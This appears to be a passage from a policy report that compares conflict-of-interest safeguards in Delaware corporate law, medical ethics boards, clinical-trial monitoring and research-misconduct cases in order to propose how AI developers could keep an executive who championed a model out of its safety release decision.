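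The table lists five marks in rough order of strength. The ranking is a judgement, since no court has ruled on anything like a model release.

| Mark | Closest comparison | Suggested consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Started the project | The medical board that opened an investigation | Disclosure |
| Controls its budget | The mayor responsible for town funds | Disclosure; recusal if her division depends on the model's income |
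| Led the training | An official reviewing her own earlier decision | Recusal |
| Promised a release date | The commissioner whose speech prejudged a case | Recusal |
| Earns a payment on launch | The mayor paid only for convictions | Recusal, unless the company removes the payment in good time |

Starting a project is the weakest tie, because an executive can decide to try something without judging it safe, and experiments on responsibility for an initial choice found at most a moderate effect. Starting a project and still controlling its budget is a stronger tie than either alone, and it would be reasonable to treat the combination as enough for recusal.

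Leading the training ranks higher because the leader made many of the decisions under review, such as which dangerous material to leave out of the training data. If the reviewers find the safeguards inadequate, they may be criticizing her work. Promising customers and investors a release date commits an executive to one outcome. Such a promise is easy to verify, but an executive who wants to keep her part in the decision can easily avoid making one.

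A bonus tied to the model's launch is the clearest reason for an executive to step aside. It is also the only one of these ties that the company can remove, since an executive who gives up the bonus will still have led the model's training. Section 455 similarly lets a judge who discovers late in a case that they own shares sell them and stay on the case, as long as the outcome could not substantially affect the shares' value.

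Chief executives will often have at least two of these ties, since they control every budget and usually announce the launches. Under the rule of necessity, courts let a judge with a conflict of interest hear a case when no other judge can. A company can avoid that situation by naming a substitute decision-maker before the project begins.

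## How company boards hand a decision to unconflicted directors

A company director sometimes has a stake in both sides of a deal, for example when the company wants to buy a business that he partly owns. Boards have long dealt with such conflicts by having someone else make the decision. They often use a special committee, a small group of directors with no stake in the deal who decide for the company. Delaware's courts and legislature made most of the rules for these committees, and many large US companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, come under Delaware law.

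### Setting up the committee

The full board appoints the committee and sets its mandate. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a committee can consist of one or more directors and can hold nearly all the board's powers. It cannot change the bylaws or approve matters that the law reserves for a stockholder vote. Within its mandate, it can bind the company without the full board's approval.

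The same law lets the board name alternates in advance to replace any committee member who is absent or disqualified, such as by a conflict. If the bylaws allow it, the remaining members can instead unanimously choose another director to fill the seat. An AI developer that gave release decisions to a board committee could name alternates before it knew which models they would be needed for.

A committee that can only give advice has little power over the people it advises. In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court repeated the conditions it had set in 2014 for buyouts by a controlling stockholder, someone who holds most of a company's votes or has equivalent power. The committee had to be independent, choose its own advisers, negotiate the price with care and have the power "to say no definitively". A majority of the other stockholders also had to approve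 the deal.

Who picks the committee's advisers matters because directors work part-time and depend on experts. A conflicted executive who picks the bankers and lawyers can influence which options the committee hears about. In a release decision, the equivalent experts would be the people who test the model and interpret the results.

### What courts check afterwards

Under the business judgement rule, judges presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and tried to serve the company, so they seldom ask whether a business decision was wise. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that a plaintiff can overcome this presumption by showing that most of the directors who approved a deal had an interest in it, or were not independent of someone who did. The court then applies a much stricter test, entire fairness, which normally requires the defendants to prove that both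 the price and the process were fair. Judges often cannot dismiss these cases early, so defendants face long and expensive litigation. This gives a conflicted director a strong reason to let a committee of unconflicted directors decide.

Delaware's courts have changed how much protection a committee provides. In 1983 the state's Supreme Court said that directors on both sides of a deal had no "safe harbor". In 1994 it held that approval by a well-functioning independent committee moved the burden of proof to the plaintiff, but it kept the strict test. The 2014 ruling let a controlling stockholder avoid that test in a buyout if both a committee and the other stockholders approved. In 2024 the court extended this double requirement to every deal that gives a controlling stockholder a special benefit.

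### The 2025 amendment

The state legislature relaxed these requirements a year later by rewriting section 144 of the General Corporation Law. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the old section provided only that a deal was not invalid merely because an interested director had helped approve it, and did not address whether the director had breached a duty. The new version, which the governor signed on 25 March 2025, sets out when a court may no longer award damages or other relief against the people involved.

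| Who has the conflict | Approval that protects the deal |
|---|---|
| A director or officer | Disinterested directors, or disinterested stockholders |
| A controlling stockholder, in most deals | A committee with power to negotiate and reject, or disinterested stockholders |
| A controlling stockholder taking the company private | Both the committee and disinterested stockholders |

The approving directors must know the material facts, act in good faith and avoid gross negligence. If most directors have a conflict over a deal involving a director or officer, the decision must go to a committee of at least two directors whom the board considers disinterested. A deal without any of these approvals can still survive a challenge if its terms are fair to the company and its stockholders.

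The rule in the first row of the table does not require recusal. A conflicted director may propose the deal, help negotiate it, attend the meeting and vote, as long as the others know about his interest and most of the disinterested directors approve. The U.S. Supreme Court was far stricter with judges in *Williams v. Pennsylvania*, where it threw out a decision because one judge should have recused himself, even though his vote was not needed. Delaware's leniency makes some sense for ordinary deals, because the conflicted director may know the business best and the main risk is that stockholders lose money. It is less suitable for decisions about releasing AI models, because a dangerous model could harm people who own no shares and never chose the directors.

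The amendment also makes it harder to challenge a director's independence. If a listed company's board finds that a director meets the stock exchange's independence rules, courts presume that he is disinterested in any deal to which he is not a party. Only "substantial and particularized facts" can overturn that presumption. Nomination by the person with the conflict is not, by itself, evidence against the director's independence. The 2024 ruling required every committee member to be independent. Now a committee's approval can stand even if a court finds that one member was not, as long as most of the independent members voted for the deal.

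The *Rutledge* case tested whether the legislature could do this. Thomas Drew Rutledge, a stockholder in Clearway Energy, claimed that the company had overpaid its majority stockholder for an asset connected with a wind project in Idaho. A committee approved the deal at $107 million, and it closed at $117 million. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) listed as undisputed that Clearway's board had judged the committee independent by New York Stock Exchange standards and that the stockholders had not voted. The committee's approval alone could end the case under the amendment, whereas under the 2024 ruling the defendants would still have faced the strict test.

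Rutledge argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken power from the Court of Chancery, the Delaware court that hears these disputes, and had wiped out a claim he already had. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026. It reasoned that the Court of Chancery still hears such claims and decides whether a committee met the conditions, although under different standards. On the second argument, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* (Jenkins, 2026) quotes the court's view that Rutledge had an expectation that the old law would continue, which is weaker than a vested right. The justices did not decide whether Clearway's committee was independent or whether the price was fair. Their ruling confirms that a legislature may treat a committee's approval as enough, but it is not evidence that committees decide well.

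### Directors who judge their colleagues

Members of a safety review often have to judge the work of people they see every week. Directors face a similar task when a stockholder brings a derivative suit, a claim on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors. Because the claim belongs to the company, the board may ask a committee to decide whether to pursue it.

*Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* (1981) is the leading case. William Maldonado had sued ten of Zapata's officers and directors. According to Quimbee's case summary, the board then gained two new outside directors and appointed them to a committee to investigate. The Delaware Supreme Court held that such a committee could ask a court to end the suit, but that the court should not simply defer to the committee.

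Strine (2003), in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, describes the resulting test in two steps. The committee must first prove that its members were independent, acted in good faith, and had reasonable grounds for their recommendation. If it succeeds, the judge may end the suit or may first decide separately what would be best for the company. The law review note *Directors' Business Judgment in Terminating Derivative Suits Subject to Judicial Review* reads *Zapata* as requiring that second step, while Strine treats it as optional. Under either reading, the committee must prove its own independence, whereas under the business judgement rule the challenger must prove a conflict.

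Strine, then a judge on the Court of Chancery, was applying this test in a case about Oracle, a software company. In January 2001 four of its directors, including the chief executive, Larry Ellison, sold shares. Ellison received more than $894 million. On 1 March the company announced that it would miss its earnings forecast, and the share price fell 21% in a day. Stockholders accused the four of insider trading. Oracle gave a committee full authority to decide what to do about the claims. The committee's two members, Hector Garcia-Molina and Joseph Grundfest, were Stanford professors who had joined the board after the sales.

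They had independent lawyers, who interviewed 70 witnesses, and they produced a report of 1,110 pages that recommended dropping the claims. Strine called the investigation extensive, but still refused to end the suit, because the committee had not proved its independence. Its report had mentioned a few links between the accused directors and Stanford. The stockholders' lawyers discovered many more:

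- Michael Boskin, one of the accused, was a Stanford professor who had taught Grundfest, and both were senior fellows at the same Stanford research institute.
- Donald Lucas, another of the accused, chaired the institute's advisory board and had given it $424,000. Its conference centre carried his name.
- Ellison had discussed paying for a scholarship programme at Stanford with a proposed budget of $170 million.

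Lucas had also led the effort to recruit the two professors to Oracle's board, with help from Boskin.

The committee replied that none of this could affect the professors' careers, since both had tenure and neither had to raise money for the university. Strine accepted those facts and agreed that nobody dominated or controlled the two men, but he thought that test too narrow. He wrote that no sensible person would think the law lets one wealthy brother on a board investigate another, even though neither needs the other's money. Directors also care about friendship and their standing among colleagues, and courts should not assume they have "unusual social bravery".

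Strine admitted that Delaware's judges had been inconsistent about this and that some had given friendship little weight. His opinion is still useful to an AI developer because it explains how people with secure jobs and no money at stake can fail to be independent. The developer's outside directors may have similar ties to the executive whose model they are judging. Fan and Nguyen (2025) observe in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that venture capital firms usually take board seats in the startups they fund, and that investments tie many AI startups to the same venture firms and large technology companies. A board may therefore have to look well beyond its usual contacts for a substitute decision-maker, and the champion should not lead that search.

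Oracle did better in a later case about its purchase of NetSuite, a software company in which Ellison owned shares. He removed himself from the process and left the decision to a special committee, according to a case summary also titled *In Re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*. After a ten-day trial, the court found that the committee had full power to decide and had negotiated at arm's length. A memorandum on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2023) notes that Ellison's potential to influence the board was not enough to trigger the strict test. The court was deciding whether he controlled the company or the deal, so its ruling does not rule out the quieter deference that had worried Strine.

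### Whether committees get better results

Takeovers are a good source of evidence because researchers can compare prices. Guhan Subramanian's *Post-Siliconix Freeze-Outs* (2007) compares two ways a controlling stockholder could buy out the other stockholders. A special committee could block a merger, but in a tender offer the buyer went directly to the other stockholders, and the committee could not stop them from selling. Subramanian found that they received less in tender offers than in mergers.

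This result fits the idea that a committee needs the power to refuse, but it does not isolate the committee's effect, because Delaware's courts reviewed mergers more strictly at the time and buyers chose which method to use. The result is also hard to apply to a safety review. A committee negotiating a takeover can see whether it gets a higher price, but a committee that delays a model may never learn whether it prevented any harm.

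### Why a champion rarely has to step aside

None of these rules would normally remove an executive from a model's safety review if her only tie to the model is that she championed it. Section 144 covers a company's deals with its directors or officers, or with organisations in which they have a role or a financial interest, and releasing a model to the public is not such a deal.

The section's definition of a material interest would also exclude most executives who champion a model. It covers a benefit that the company and its stockholders do not generally share, if it would reasonably be expected to impair a director's objectivity. When a model succeeds, the stockholders gain along with the executive who backed it. A bonus she receives only if the model launches is different, because it goes to her alone.

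The definition also includes "the avoidance of a detriment", so a lawyer could argue that an executive who championed a model has a material interest in not being proved wrong in public. But that argument would give nearly every executive a conflict over her own past decisions. The business judgement rule exists partly so that directors can back risky projects they believe in without defending each failure in court. Stockholders accept this protection because they share the profits when a risk pays off, but the public has not agreed to it.

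Directors can even rely on the champion's own account of a model's risks. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on an officer's report if they reasonably believe the subject is within the officer's expertise. The research director who led the model's training would usually meet that description.

A board can be stricter than the law requires. Under the General Corporation Law, officers have the duties that the bylaws or a board resolution give them. A board could therefore resolve that the chief executive may not approve the release of a model she championed, and that a committee of directors will decide instead. It could give the committee the power to block the release and a budget for its own technical advisers.

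### What boards must do about product safety

Delaware law imposes some duties on directors when a product could kill people. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A stockholder sued the directors, and the Delaware Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. According to the complaint, the board had no committee responsible for food safety and no regular process for discussing it, and managers had received worrying reports that never reached the directors. The court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring and reporting the risks most central to the business, and that general updates from managers about operations were not enough.

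In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. The stockholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss the subject regularly, so the directors had no dependable way of hearing what Boeing's engineers knew. The court also let the stockholders pursue a claim that the board had ignored the warning from the first crash. Both rulings came before trial, when judges assume that a complaint's factual allegations are true.

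These cases require directors to make an honest effort to learn about serious dangers and to respond to warnings, but directors don't have to make the right decision. Plaintiffs generally have to prove bad faith, which is difficult. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Section 144’s Statutory Safe Harbor Procedures* (2026) mentions a separate provision that shields directors from damages for carelessness alone.

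Stockholders who claim that a board neglected a risk also need the board's own papers as evidence. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025), which rewrote section 144, now limits most inspections to formal records, such as board minutes, documents the directors received, and directors' and officers' questionnaires about their independence. An email in which a champion pressed a tester to finish early would usually not be among these records.

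A court would probably regard catastrophic misuse as a central risk for a company whose main product is an AI model. If so, the company's directors would need regular reports on the model's safeguards and dangerous abilities. But under *Marchand* and the Boeing ruling, the executive who championed the model could still write those reports, present them to the board and then decide whether to release the model.

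Fan and Nguyen want company law to require every AI startup's board to have an AI safety committee. That would give directors a regular occasion to discuss safety, which Blue Bell's board lacked. Legislators would also have to decide who may sit on the committee, since OpenAI's safety committee began with its chief executive as a member.

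## How medical ethics boards hear an investigator without giving them a vote

Delaware law lets a company director with a conflict of interest attend the meeting and vote. US rules for medical research are stricter, even though there too the person with the conflict often knows the most. Before doctors test a new drug on people, an institutional review board, often called an ethics board, has to approve the study. Many board members work at the hospital or university where the study will take place and run their own studies, so the board eventually has to review a member's project.

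Two federal regulations govern these institutional review boards (IRBs). 21 CFR Part 56 covers research on products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, and 45 CFR Part 46 covers research that the federal government funds or conducts. Under both, a member with a conflicting interest in a project may not take part in its review "except to provide information requested by the IRB" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). The board therefore decides what information it wants from the member, who has no right to speak in defence of her study.

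### What counts as a conflicting interest

The regulations do not define a conflicting interest. The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) had to define one for a board that reviewed childhood cancer trials, because some of the board's members belonged to the network of doctors who ran those trials. OHRP (2005) first held that a member had a conflict if she could reasonably expect to enrol patients in the trial under review. The National Cancer Institute, which was responsible for the board, objected that this definition was too broad.

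They settled on a narrower test, under which a member has a conflict if she designed or wrote the study, has a prominent role in the committee submitting it, or will analyse or publish its data. The interests that count include authorship, academic advancement and professional reputation as well as money. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) extended the test to members who had already enrolled a patient or identified one as a candidate, because a member who identifies a candidate becomes "an advocate for and promoter of that protocol" (the study's plan).

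This comes close to an official definition of a champion, based on what the member has done. A member who only expects to enrol patients one day does not meet it. By the same reasoning, an executive who expects her division to use a new model could still review it, but one who has begun signing up customers for it could not.

### A meeting, step by step

The hospital group Parkview publishes the procedure that its ethics board follows. Under Parkview's *SOP* (2025), a meeting at which one member has a conflict runs like this:

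1. The chair asks whether anyone has a conflicting interest in any item on the agenda, and notes the answers.
2. When the board reaches the study, the other members put their questions to the conflicted member.
3. She leaves the room, or disconnects if she is attending remotely.
4. The reviewer assigned to the study leads the remaining members through the criteria for approval.
5. A member proposes a decision, such as approving the study or requiring changes, and the board votes.
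6. The chair invites her back.

The investigator does not present her own study to the board. UTHealth Houston's *Conflicts of Interest* policy explicitly bars the board from assigning a study to a reviewer who has a conflict of interest in it. The choice of presenter matters because whoever summarises a long file for busy colleagues decides which problems they hear about first.

She also leaves before the discussion, so she never hears her colleagues' objections and cannot lobby against them. However, she cannot correct a mistake they make after she has gone. The regulations partly remedy this by requiring a board that turns a study down to give its reasons in writing and let the investigator respond, in person or in writing.

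Mid Michigan College lets investigators who do not belong to the board answer questions at the meeting but not stay for the vote, even if their departure leaves too few members to continue. Other boards don't invite them at all, and the chair or staff collect answers by phone or email beforehand. *Study analyzes impact of investigator attendance on IRB review efficiency* describes research that found no difference in efficiency between the two approaches, though a larger study might have found one. For an AI developer, written questions would also leave a record of what the champion told the reviewers.

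### Counting the members who remain

An ethics board can vote only if a majority of its members are present, including at least one whose main concerns are not scientific. To approve a study, a majority of those present must vote for it. According to FDA's *Minutes of Institutional Review Board (IRB) Meetings* (2017), guidance issued jointly with OHRP, a member who steps aside does not count towards the quorum, and the minutes may not record her as abstaining.

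Whether a member abstains or recuses herself can decide whether the board can vote. Suppose six members of a ten-member board attend. If one abstains, she still counts as present, so the board can vote and the study needs four votes to pass. If she recuses herself, the five who remain are too few to vote. Boards can prevent this by appointing alternates, who may replace a member for a single study.

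The guidance asks boards to record in the minutes which member stepped aside and why. The minutes must also include the number of votes on each side, the grounds for any refusal or required change, and a summary of any dispute, but they need not show how each member voted. Boards have broken the rules by recording only that a motion "passed unanimously". Government inspectors may read the minutes, so someone outside the institution can check whether a conflicted member took part.

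### What board members admit to

Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed ethics board members at leading US medical schools and teaching hospitals in 2005, published the results in 2006, and repeated the survey in 2014. The table compares 439 members in 2005 with 493 in 2014. Its figures come from *Industry Relationships Among Academic Institutional Review Board Members* (Vogeli, Applebaum and colleagues, 2015) and the journal's press release, *Study suggests progress in reporting, management of IRB conflicts of interest* (2015).

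| Share of members who | 2005 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a relationship with industry | 37.2% | 32.1% |
| Always disclosed it, among those with a conflict | 54.9% | 80.0% |
| Voted on a study despite a conflict, among those with one | 35.2% | 24.9% |
| Thought another member had not disclosed a tie properly | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| Felt pressure from their institution or department to approve a study | 18.6% | 10.0% |

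Disclosure improved a great deal, but the falls in industry relationships and in voting despite a conflict were not statistically significant. The estimates in the second and third rows are imprecise (the true share of conflicted members who always disclosed in 2014 could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 89%), so the drop in voting may be real. About a quarter of the members with a conflict in 2014 still admitted voting on a study when they should have left the room, and some others may not have admitted it.

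The Harvard Gazette (2009) reports a separate survey of board chairs, in which every chair who had dealt with a conflict in the past year said that no conflicted member had voted. This does not strictly contradict the survey of members, because the chairs were describing one year and the members were asked whether they had ever voted despite a conflict. But Campbell, who worked on both surveys, concluded that many chairs did not know how their members behaved.

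*Members of the Same Club* (Klitzman, 2011) draws on two-hour interviews with 46 ethics board chairs, administrators and members at 34 institutions. Members often decided for themselves whether to step aside. One chair let members with conflicts of interest join the discussion as long as they did not vote. Klitzman points out that someone who stays can sway colleagues just by listening to what they say. Another interviewee said a meeting where an investigator explained his study was like a "locker room", with the men chatting like old friends.

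The interviews also include a good argument for hearing from the person with the conflict. When a plan to give a drug to healthy volunteers struck one board as slightly crazy, a colleague from the research group behind the plan was able to explain it. The board was still tough on that group's studies. On another board, the only member who knew the field was a cardiologist who consulted for all the relevant companies and so could not review their studies. The first board could get what it needed by asking questions, but the second needed an expert to judge the study, which is harder to arrange. For this, the regulations let a board bring in an outside specialist who advises but does not vote.

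None of this shows how often a member with a conflict of interest changed a decision. Researchers have examined that question more directly using votes on US drug advisory panels.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy experiment at the University of Pennsylvania. Klitzman recounts that the lead investigator turned out to own shares in a company that could gain millions of dollars, depending on the results. The university also had a stake in the company.

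The conflict rule for ethics boards does not cover the investigator's stake in a study or the university's. It applies to board members, and an investigator can run a study without being one. A university's investment is even harder to deal with, because the regulations require only one member with no connection to the institution, so most of the board may work for the university.

The shares do not prove that anyone risked Gelsinger's life for money. A board member Klitzman interviewed blamed scandals like this one on researchers' egos as well as their finances, and described investigators who were very aggressive about recruiting and treating patients.

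By 2011, investigators generally had to disclose their interests to their universities and could hold no more than $10,000 in a company whose product they were testing. Institutions faced less pressure to deal with their own conflicts. BioCentury's *HHS releases conflict of interest guidance* reports draft federal guidance under which an institution may have a conflict when it tests the product of a company in which it has an interest. Yet one of Klitzman's interviewees said his institution had detailed rules for staff conflicts but none for its own. Its administrators had blocked a study of whether lower-paid employees had equal access to health care. They cited the confidentiality of medical records, but the findings could also have embarrassed them.

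### Keeping results from the sponsor

Drug companies have a stake in their own trials, and in larger trials they often can't see everything. Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes a data monitoring committee as a team of experts who regularly review a trial's data and recommend whether to continue, change or stop it. The committee makes its recommendation to the sponsor, which is the company or other organisation that started the trial. The FDA requires such a committee only for some emergency research in which patients cannot give consent, but sponsors may set one up for other trials.

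The monitoring committee holds two kinds of session. In closed sessions, its members can compare results for patients taking the drug with results for those who are not. The sponsor's representatives can attend open sessions, which do not reveal that comparison. A company that knew halfway through a trial that patients on its drug were doing better might be tempted to end the trial before the side effects became clear. The FDA's 2024 draft guidance extends the restriction to the steering committee that helps run the trial. According to Clinical Leader (2024), steering committee members should never see results broken down by treatment group and should meet the monitoring committee only in open sessions.

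The monitoring committee can only make a recommendation, and the sponsor formally decides whether to stop the trial. This is probably because the sponsor is responsible for the whole trial. It has to deal with the hospitals and the regulator, and it may know about problems in its other trials that the committee has not seen. If the committee could order a halt, it would also be responsible for the consequences, without the staff to manage them.

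A sponsor that ignored a warning from the data monitoring committee could still be found out. The committee keeps separate minutes of its open and closed sessions, and the FDA can ask for copies when the trial ends, according to Hogan Lovells' *How to use a data monitoring committee in clinical trials*. If the committee recommends a change because patients are having more serious side effects than expected, the sponsor may have to report that to the FDA. The ethics board can also suspend a study that has caused unexpected serious harm. It doesn't need the sponsor's agreement, which is partly why the sponsor's discretion is tolerable.

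### What would work for a release decision

A developer could copy the ethics board's procedure almost unchanged. The research director who led a model's training would answer the reviewers' questions and leave before they discussed the answers. An alternate would take her place, and the minutes would record the reason.

Closed sessions would need more adaptation, because the people building a model's safeguards have to see test results during development to fix problems. For the last round of tests before release, though, the testers could report to the review body first, so the champion couldn't end the testing as soon as the scores looked good.

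These procedures would achieve little if the champion also made the final decision. eCFR's *Institutional Review Boards* lets hospital officials block a study that the ethics board has approved, but not approve one that it has refused. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no such veto, so a chief executive who left its meeting could still overrule its advice.

Some of the rules for medical ethics boards suit drug trials better than AI models. A single reviewer may approve certain low-risk studies, but only the full board can reject them, which protects investigators from one hostile colleague. For a powerful model, the greater danger is that one person approves it too easily. Under the regulations, boards should also ignore the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, but reviewers of an AI model have to consider what strangers might do with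 it years later.

The biggest difference between an ethics board and an AI developer's reviewers is how much their employer could lose from a rejection. Board members may want to help a colleague or keep a sponsor's business, but the board does not own the drug, and turning down one study rarely threatens the institution that employs them. An AI developer's reviewers may be deciding whether their employer can sell its main product that year.

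Medicine sometimes moves the decision outside the institution. The federal rules in the eCFR generally require a federally funded study at several US institutions to rely on a single ethics board, so a hospital may have to accept the judgement of a board it does not run. AI developers could likewise agree to submit their models to a shared outside board with the power to reject them. Klitzman's interviewees described investigators shopping around for a lenient board, and commercial boards depending on fees from the people they review. To prevent the same problems, a developer should not be able to choose which board reviews its model or replace a board that rejects it.

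## How research misconduct cases separate investigators from deciders

When a scientist is accused of faking results, her own university usually investigates, though it may have hired her, promoted her and advertised her discoveries. AI developers also investigate themselves, as OpenAI did after a security incident in 2026. Federal rules for American universities address this conflict of interest partly by having different people investigate and decide the case.

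### From allegation to verdict

The federal rule, 42 CFR Part 93, covers institutions that receive or apply for research money from the US Public Health Service. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rewrote it in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), which governs allegations that institutions receive from 1 January 2026. The rule defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest mistakes. The institution must prove that the scientist acted at least recklessly. A case can pass through four stages.

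| Stage | Who acts | Question | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Research integrity officer or another official | Does the rule cover the allegation, and is it specific enough to check? | None |
| Inquiry | An official or a committee | Might the allegation have substance? | 90 days, or longer with written reasons |
| Investigation | A committee | Did misconduct occur? | 180 days, including the decision, unless extended |
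| Decision | Deciding official | Does the institution find misconduct? | Within the same 180 days |

Once an allegation passes the assessment, the institution must promptly secure the notebooks, data and other records, if possible before or when it notifies the accused scientist. An AI developer could likewise preserve a model's test logs before telling the executive who championed the model that someone has questioned the logs.

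The investigating committee must interview the accused, the accuser and other available witnesses. The accused receives transcripts of the witnesses' interviews but may not attend them, so a junior researcher does not have to criticise her supervisor to his face. The accused then has 30 days to comment on a draft report. In the final report, the committee states for each allegation whether it recommends a finding of misconduct.

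The deciding official determines whether misconduct occurred, and cannot also be the research integrity officer, who administers the procedure. The official can reject the committee's recommendation. The rule requires a written decision stating the finding and what the institution will do about it, but does not explicitly require reasons for disagreeing with the committee. An official could therefore dismiss months of work in one sentence. The main protection is that the committee's report goes to the federal Office of Research Integrity (ORI) along with the decision.

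### Conflict checks and federal oversight

Nobody who carries out any part of the process may have "unresolved personal, professional, or financial conflicts of interest" with the accused, the accuser or the witnesses. For committee members, the institution must address even a perceived conflict. The word "unresolved" allows remedies short of recusal. The rule describes ties to people rather than a stake in the outcome. An official who had pushed through the accused scientist's appointment might have a professional conflict, but the rule does not specify this. It also does not treat the university's wish to avoid a scandal as a conflict.

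HHS proposed a passage about letting the accused and the accuser object to committee members, but dropped it as merely illustrative, so institutions may still allow objections but don't have to. *Modernizing the Handling of Research Misconduct* (2026), from ACRP, a professional association for clinical researchers, advises institutions to confirm that their committees have clear safeguards against conflicts of interest and to consider practicing with mock investigations.

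ORI can send a deficient case back, make its own finding of misconduct, or take over an institution's cases. It can also revoke the assurance that an institution needs to receive funding. But it learns much less about cases that end early. An institution must send ORI its inquiry report within 30 days of deciding that an investigation is warranted. If it drops the case before making that decision, it normally only has to keep a file that ORI may ask to see. An official who wanted to protect a colleague would attract the least attention by ending the case at the initial assessment.

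The rule is stricter about the federal judge who hears a scientist's appeal against an ORI finding. Either side can ask the judge to withdraw over an apparent conflict, and if the judge refuses, they can appeal to the chief judge. The rule gives no one a similar right to challenge a university's deciding official.

### The surgeon the Karolinska Institute wanted to keep

A case in Sweden shows why such a challenge might be useful. In 2011 and 2012, the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini implanted synthetic windpipes, coated with the patients' own bone marrow cells, in three people at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm. He was also a visiting professor at the neighbouring Karolinska Institute, a medical university. All three patients later died, the last in 2017.

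The vice-chancellor, who heads the university, had started Macchiarini's recruitment in 2009. *Karolinska Institutet and the Macchiarini case* (Heckscher, Carlberg and Gahmberg, 2016), an external inquiry commissioned by the university's board, found that she dealt with him personally and overstepped the university's own division of authority. The head of the department that would employ him thought the decision had already been made. The university received references saying that his CV contained falsehoods and that an Italian institution had blocked him from a professorship, but nobody passed them on to the recruitment committee. The hospital had doubts about him. According to Region Stockholm's *The Macchiarini case* (2016), senior managers at the university were distinctly keener on him than those at the hospital, and pressure from the university seems to have contributed to the hospital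 hiring him too.

Anders Hamsten became vice-chancellor in January 2013, so he had not recruited Macchiarini. But he actively helped prepare the extension of Macchiarini's contract that year, and like his predecessor he made it known that he wanted a permanent chair for the surgeon. Karolinska Institutet's *Heckscher* reports that Sten Heckscher, the former judge who led the inquiry, described emails that told a head of department exactly what result to achieve while assuring her that the decision was hers. Nobody evaluated Macchiarini's work before the extension. The department asked him to describe it himself and used his description in its proposal. That same year, the hospital stopped the operations and ended its part of his contract.

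The inquiry did not report that either vice-chancellor stood to gain money. They had a stake because they had backed the surgeon, and so did the university, which had listed the operations among its research successes. By the signs of championing described earlier, Hamsten resembled an executive who inherits a project, extends its funding and tells her staff that she wants it to continue.

### The finding Hamsten rejected

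In 2014 four doctors at the hospital accused Macchiarini of describing his results too favourably in seven articles, six on the human operations and one on an artificial oesophagus in rats. Three of the doctors had co-written some of the articles. Under the university's procedure, Hamsten, as vice-chancellor, had to open the investigation and decide the case. He appointed an outsider, Bengt Gerdin, a retired professor from Uppsala University, to examine the evidence. On 13 May 2015 Gerdin concluded that Macchiarini was guilty of misconduct.

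Macchiarini and his co-authors replied with more than 1,000 pages of comments and documents. On 28 August Hamsten cleared him. In a statement from Karolinska Institutet (2015), he said that Gerdin's work had been extremely valuable but that Gerdin had lacked important data on two of the patients. He said the articles had flaws, but that these did not amount to misconduct. The university declined to consider whether Macchiarini had needed permits for the operations, because the definition of misconduct it used did not cover them.

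New evidence can be a good reason for a decider to reject an investigator's finding. But Hamsten had not asked Gerdin for his view of the new material. Heckscher and colleagues thought Hamsten should have, since he relied on it to overturn Gerdin's opinion, and they called the decision poorly justified. They also found that the university had not given Gerdin all the information he requested. By December, Gerdin had reviewed the decision and the later material on his own initiative, and he told Hamsten he stood by his conclusion.

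In January 2016 Swedish television broadcast a documentary about the patients. Hamsten resigned the following month, saying he no longer had the credibility to lead. The university reopened the case and sent the articles to a national expert group, which it could have consulted from the start. According to Karolinska Institutet's timeline, *The Macchiarini case*, the group found misconduct in the rat study in September 2016 and issued its statement on the other six articles in October 2017. On 25 June 2018 the university's new head, Ole Petter Ottersen, reversed Hamsten's decision on those six. He found seven researchers responsible for misconduct, including Macchiarini and one of the doctors who had reported him.

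Ottersen also departed from the advice of the outside experts, who had held every author responsible. Karolinska Institutet's *Seven researchers responsible for scientific misconduct in Macchiarini case* (2018) explains that the university had examined the part each of the 43 authors played. The university blamed 31 of them without finding misconduct and cleared another five. Ottersen had arrived in 2017, after the university dismissed Macchiarini, so he had no earlier support for the surgeon to defend. He could also explain his disagreement with the experts author by author.

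Hamsten's stake may not have distorted his judgement. Someone with no connection to Macchiarini might also have given weight to 1,000 pages of new documents, and the university had images from the documentary by the time it reopened the case. But Gerdin did not change his view when he saw the later material, which suggests that the material was far from conclusive. A decider without Hamsten's history would at least have had less reason to accept the defence without checking it.

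The same sequence of events could occur at an AI developer if reviewers found a model's safeguards inadequate, its builders submitted new test results, and the chief executive approved the release based on those results. The reviewers should assess the new results before the executive decides, and anyone who then overrules the reviewers should have to answer their objections in writing.

### Stanford's trustees and their president

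In November 2022 The Stanford Daily, a student newspaper, reported concerns about altered images in papers co-written by Marc Tessier-Lavigne, a neuroscientist who had been Stanford University's president since 2016. Any official he asked to investigate would have worked for him, so the board of trustees took over and formed a special committee, much as company directors do when executives have a conflict of interest.

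One of its members, Felix Baker, soon left. His investment firm held a stake worth about $18 million in Denali Therapeutics, a biotechnology company that Tessier-Lavigne had co-founded. This tie was easy to check, but the public learned of it from the student newspaper. The trustees who stayed had a less obvious problem, because the board had chosen Tessier-Lavigne as president and a finding against him would reflect on that choice.

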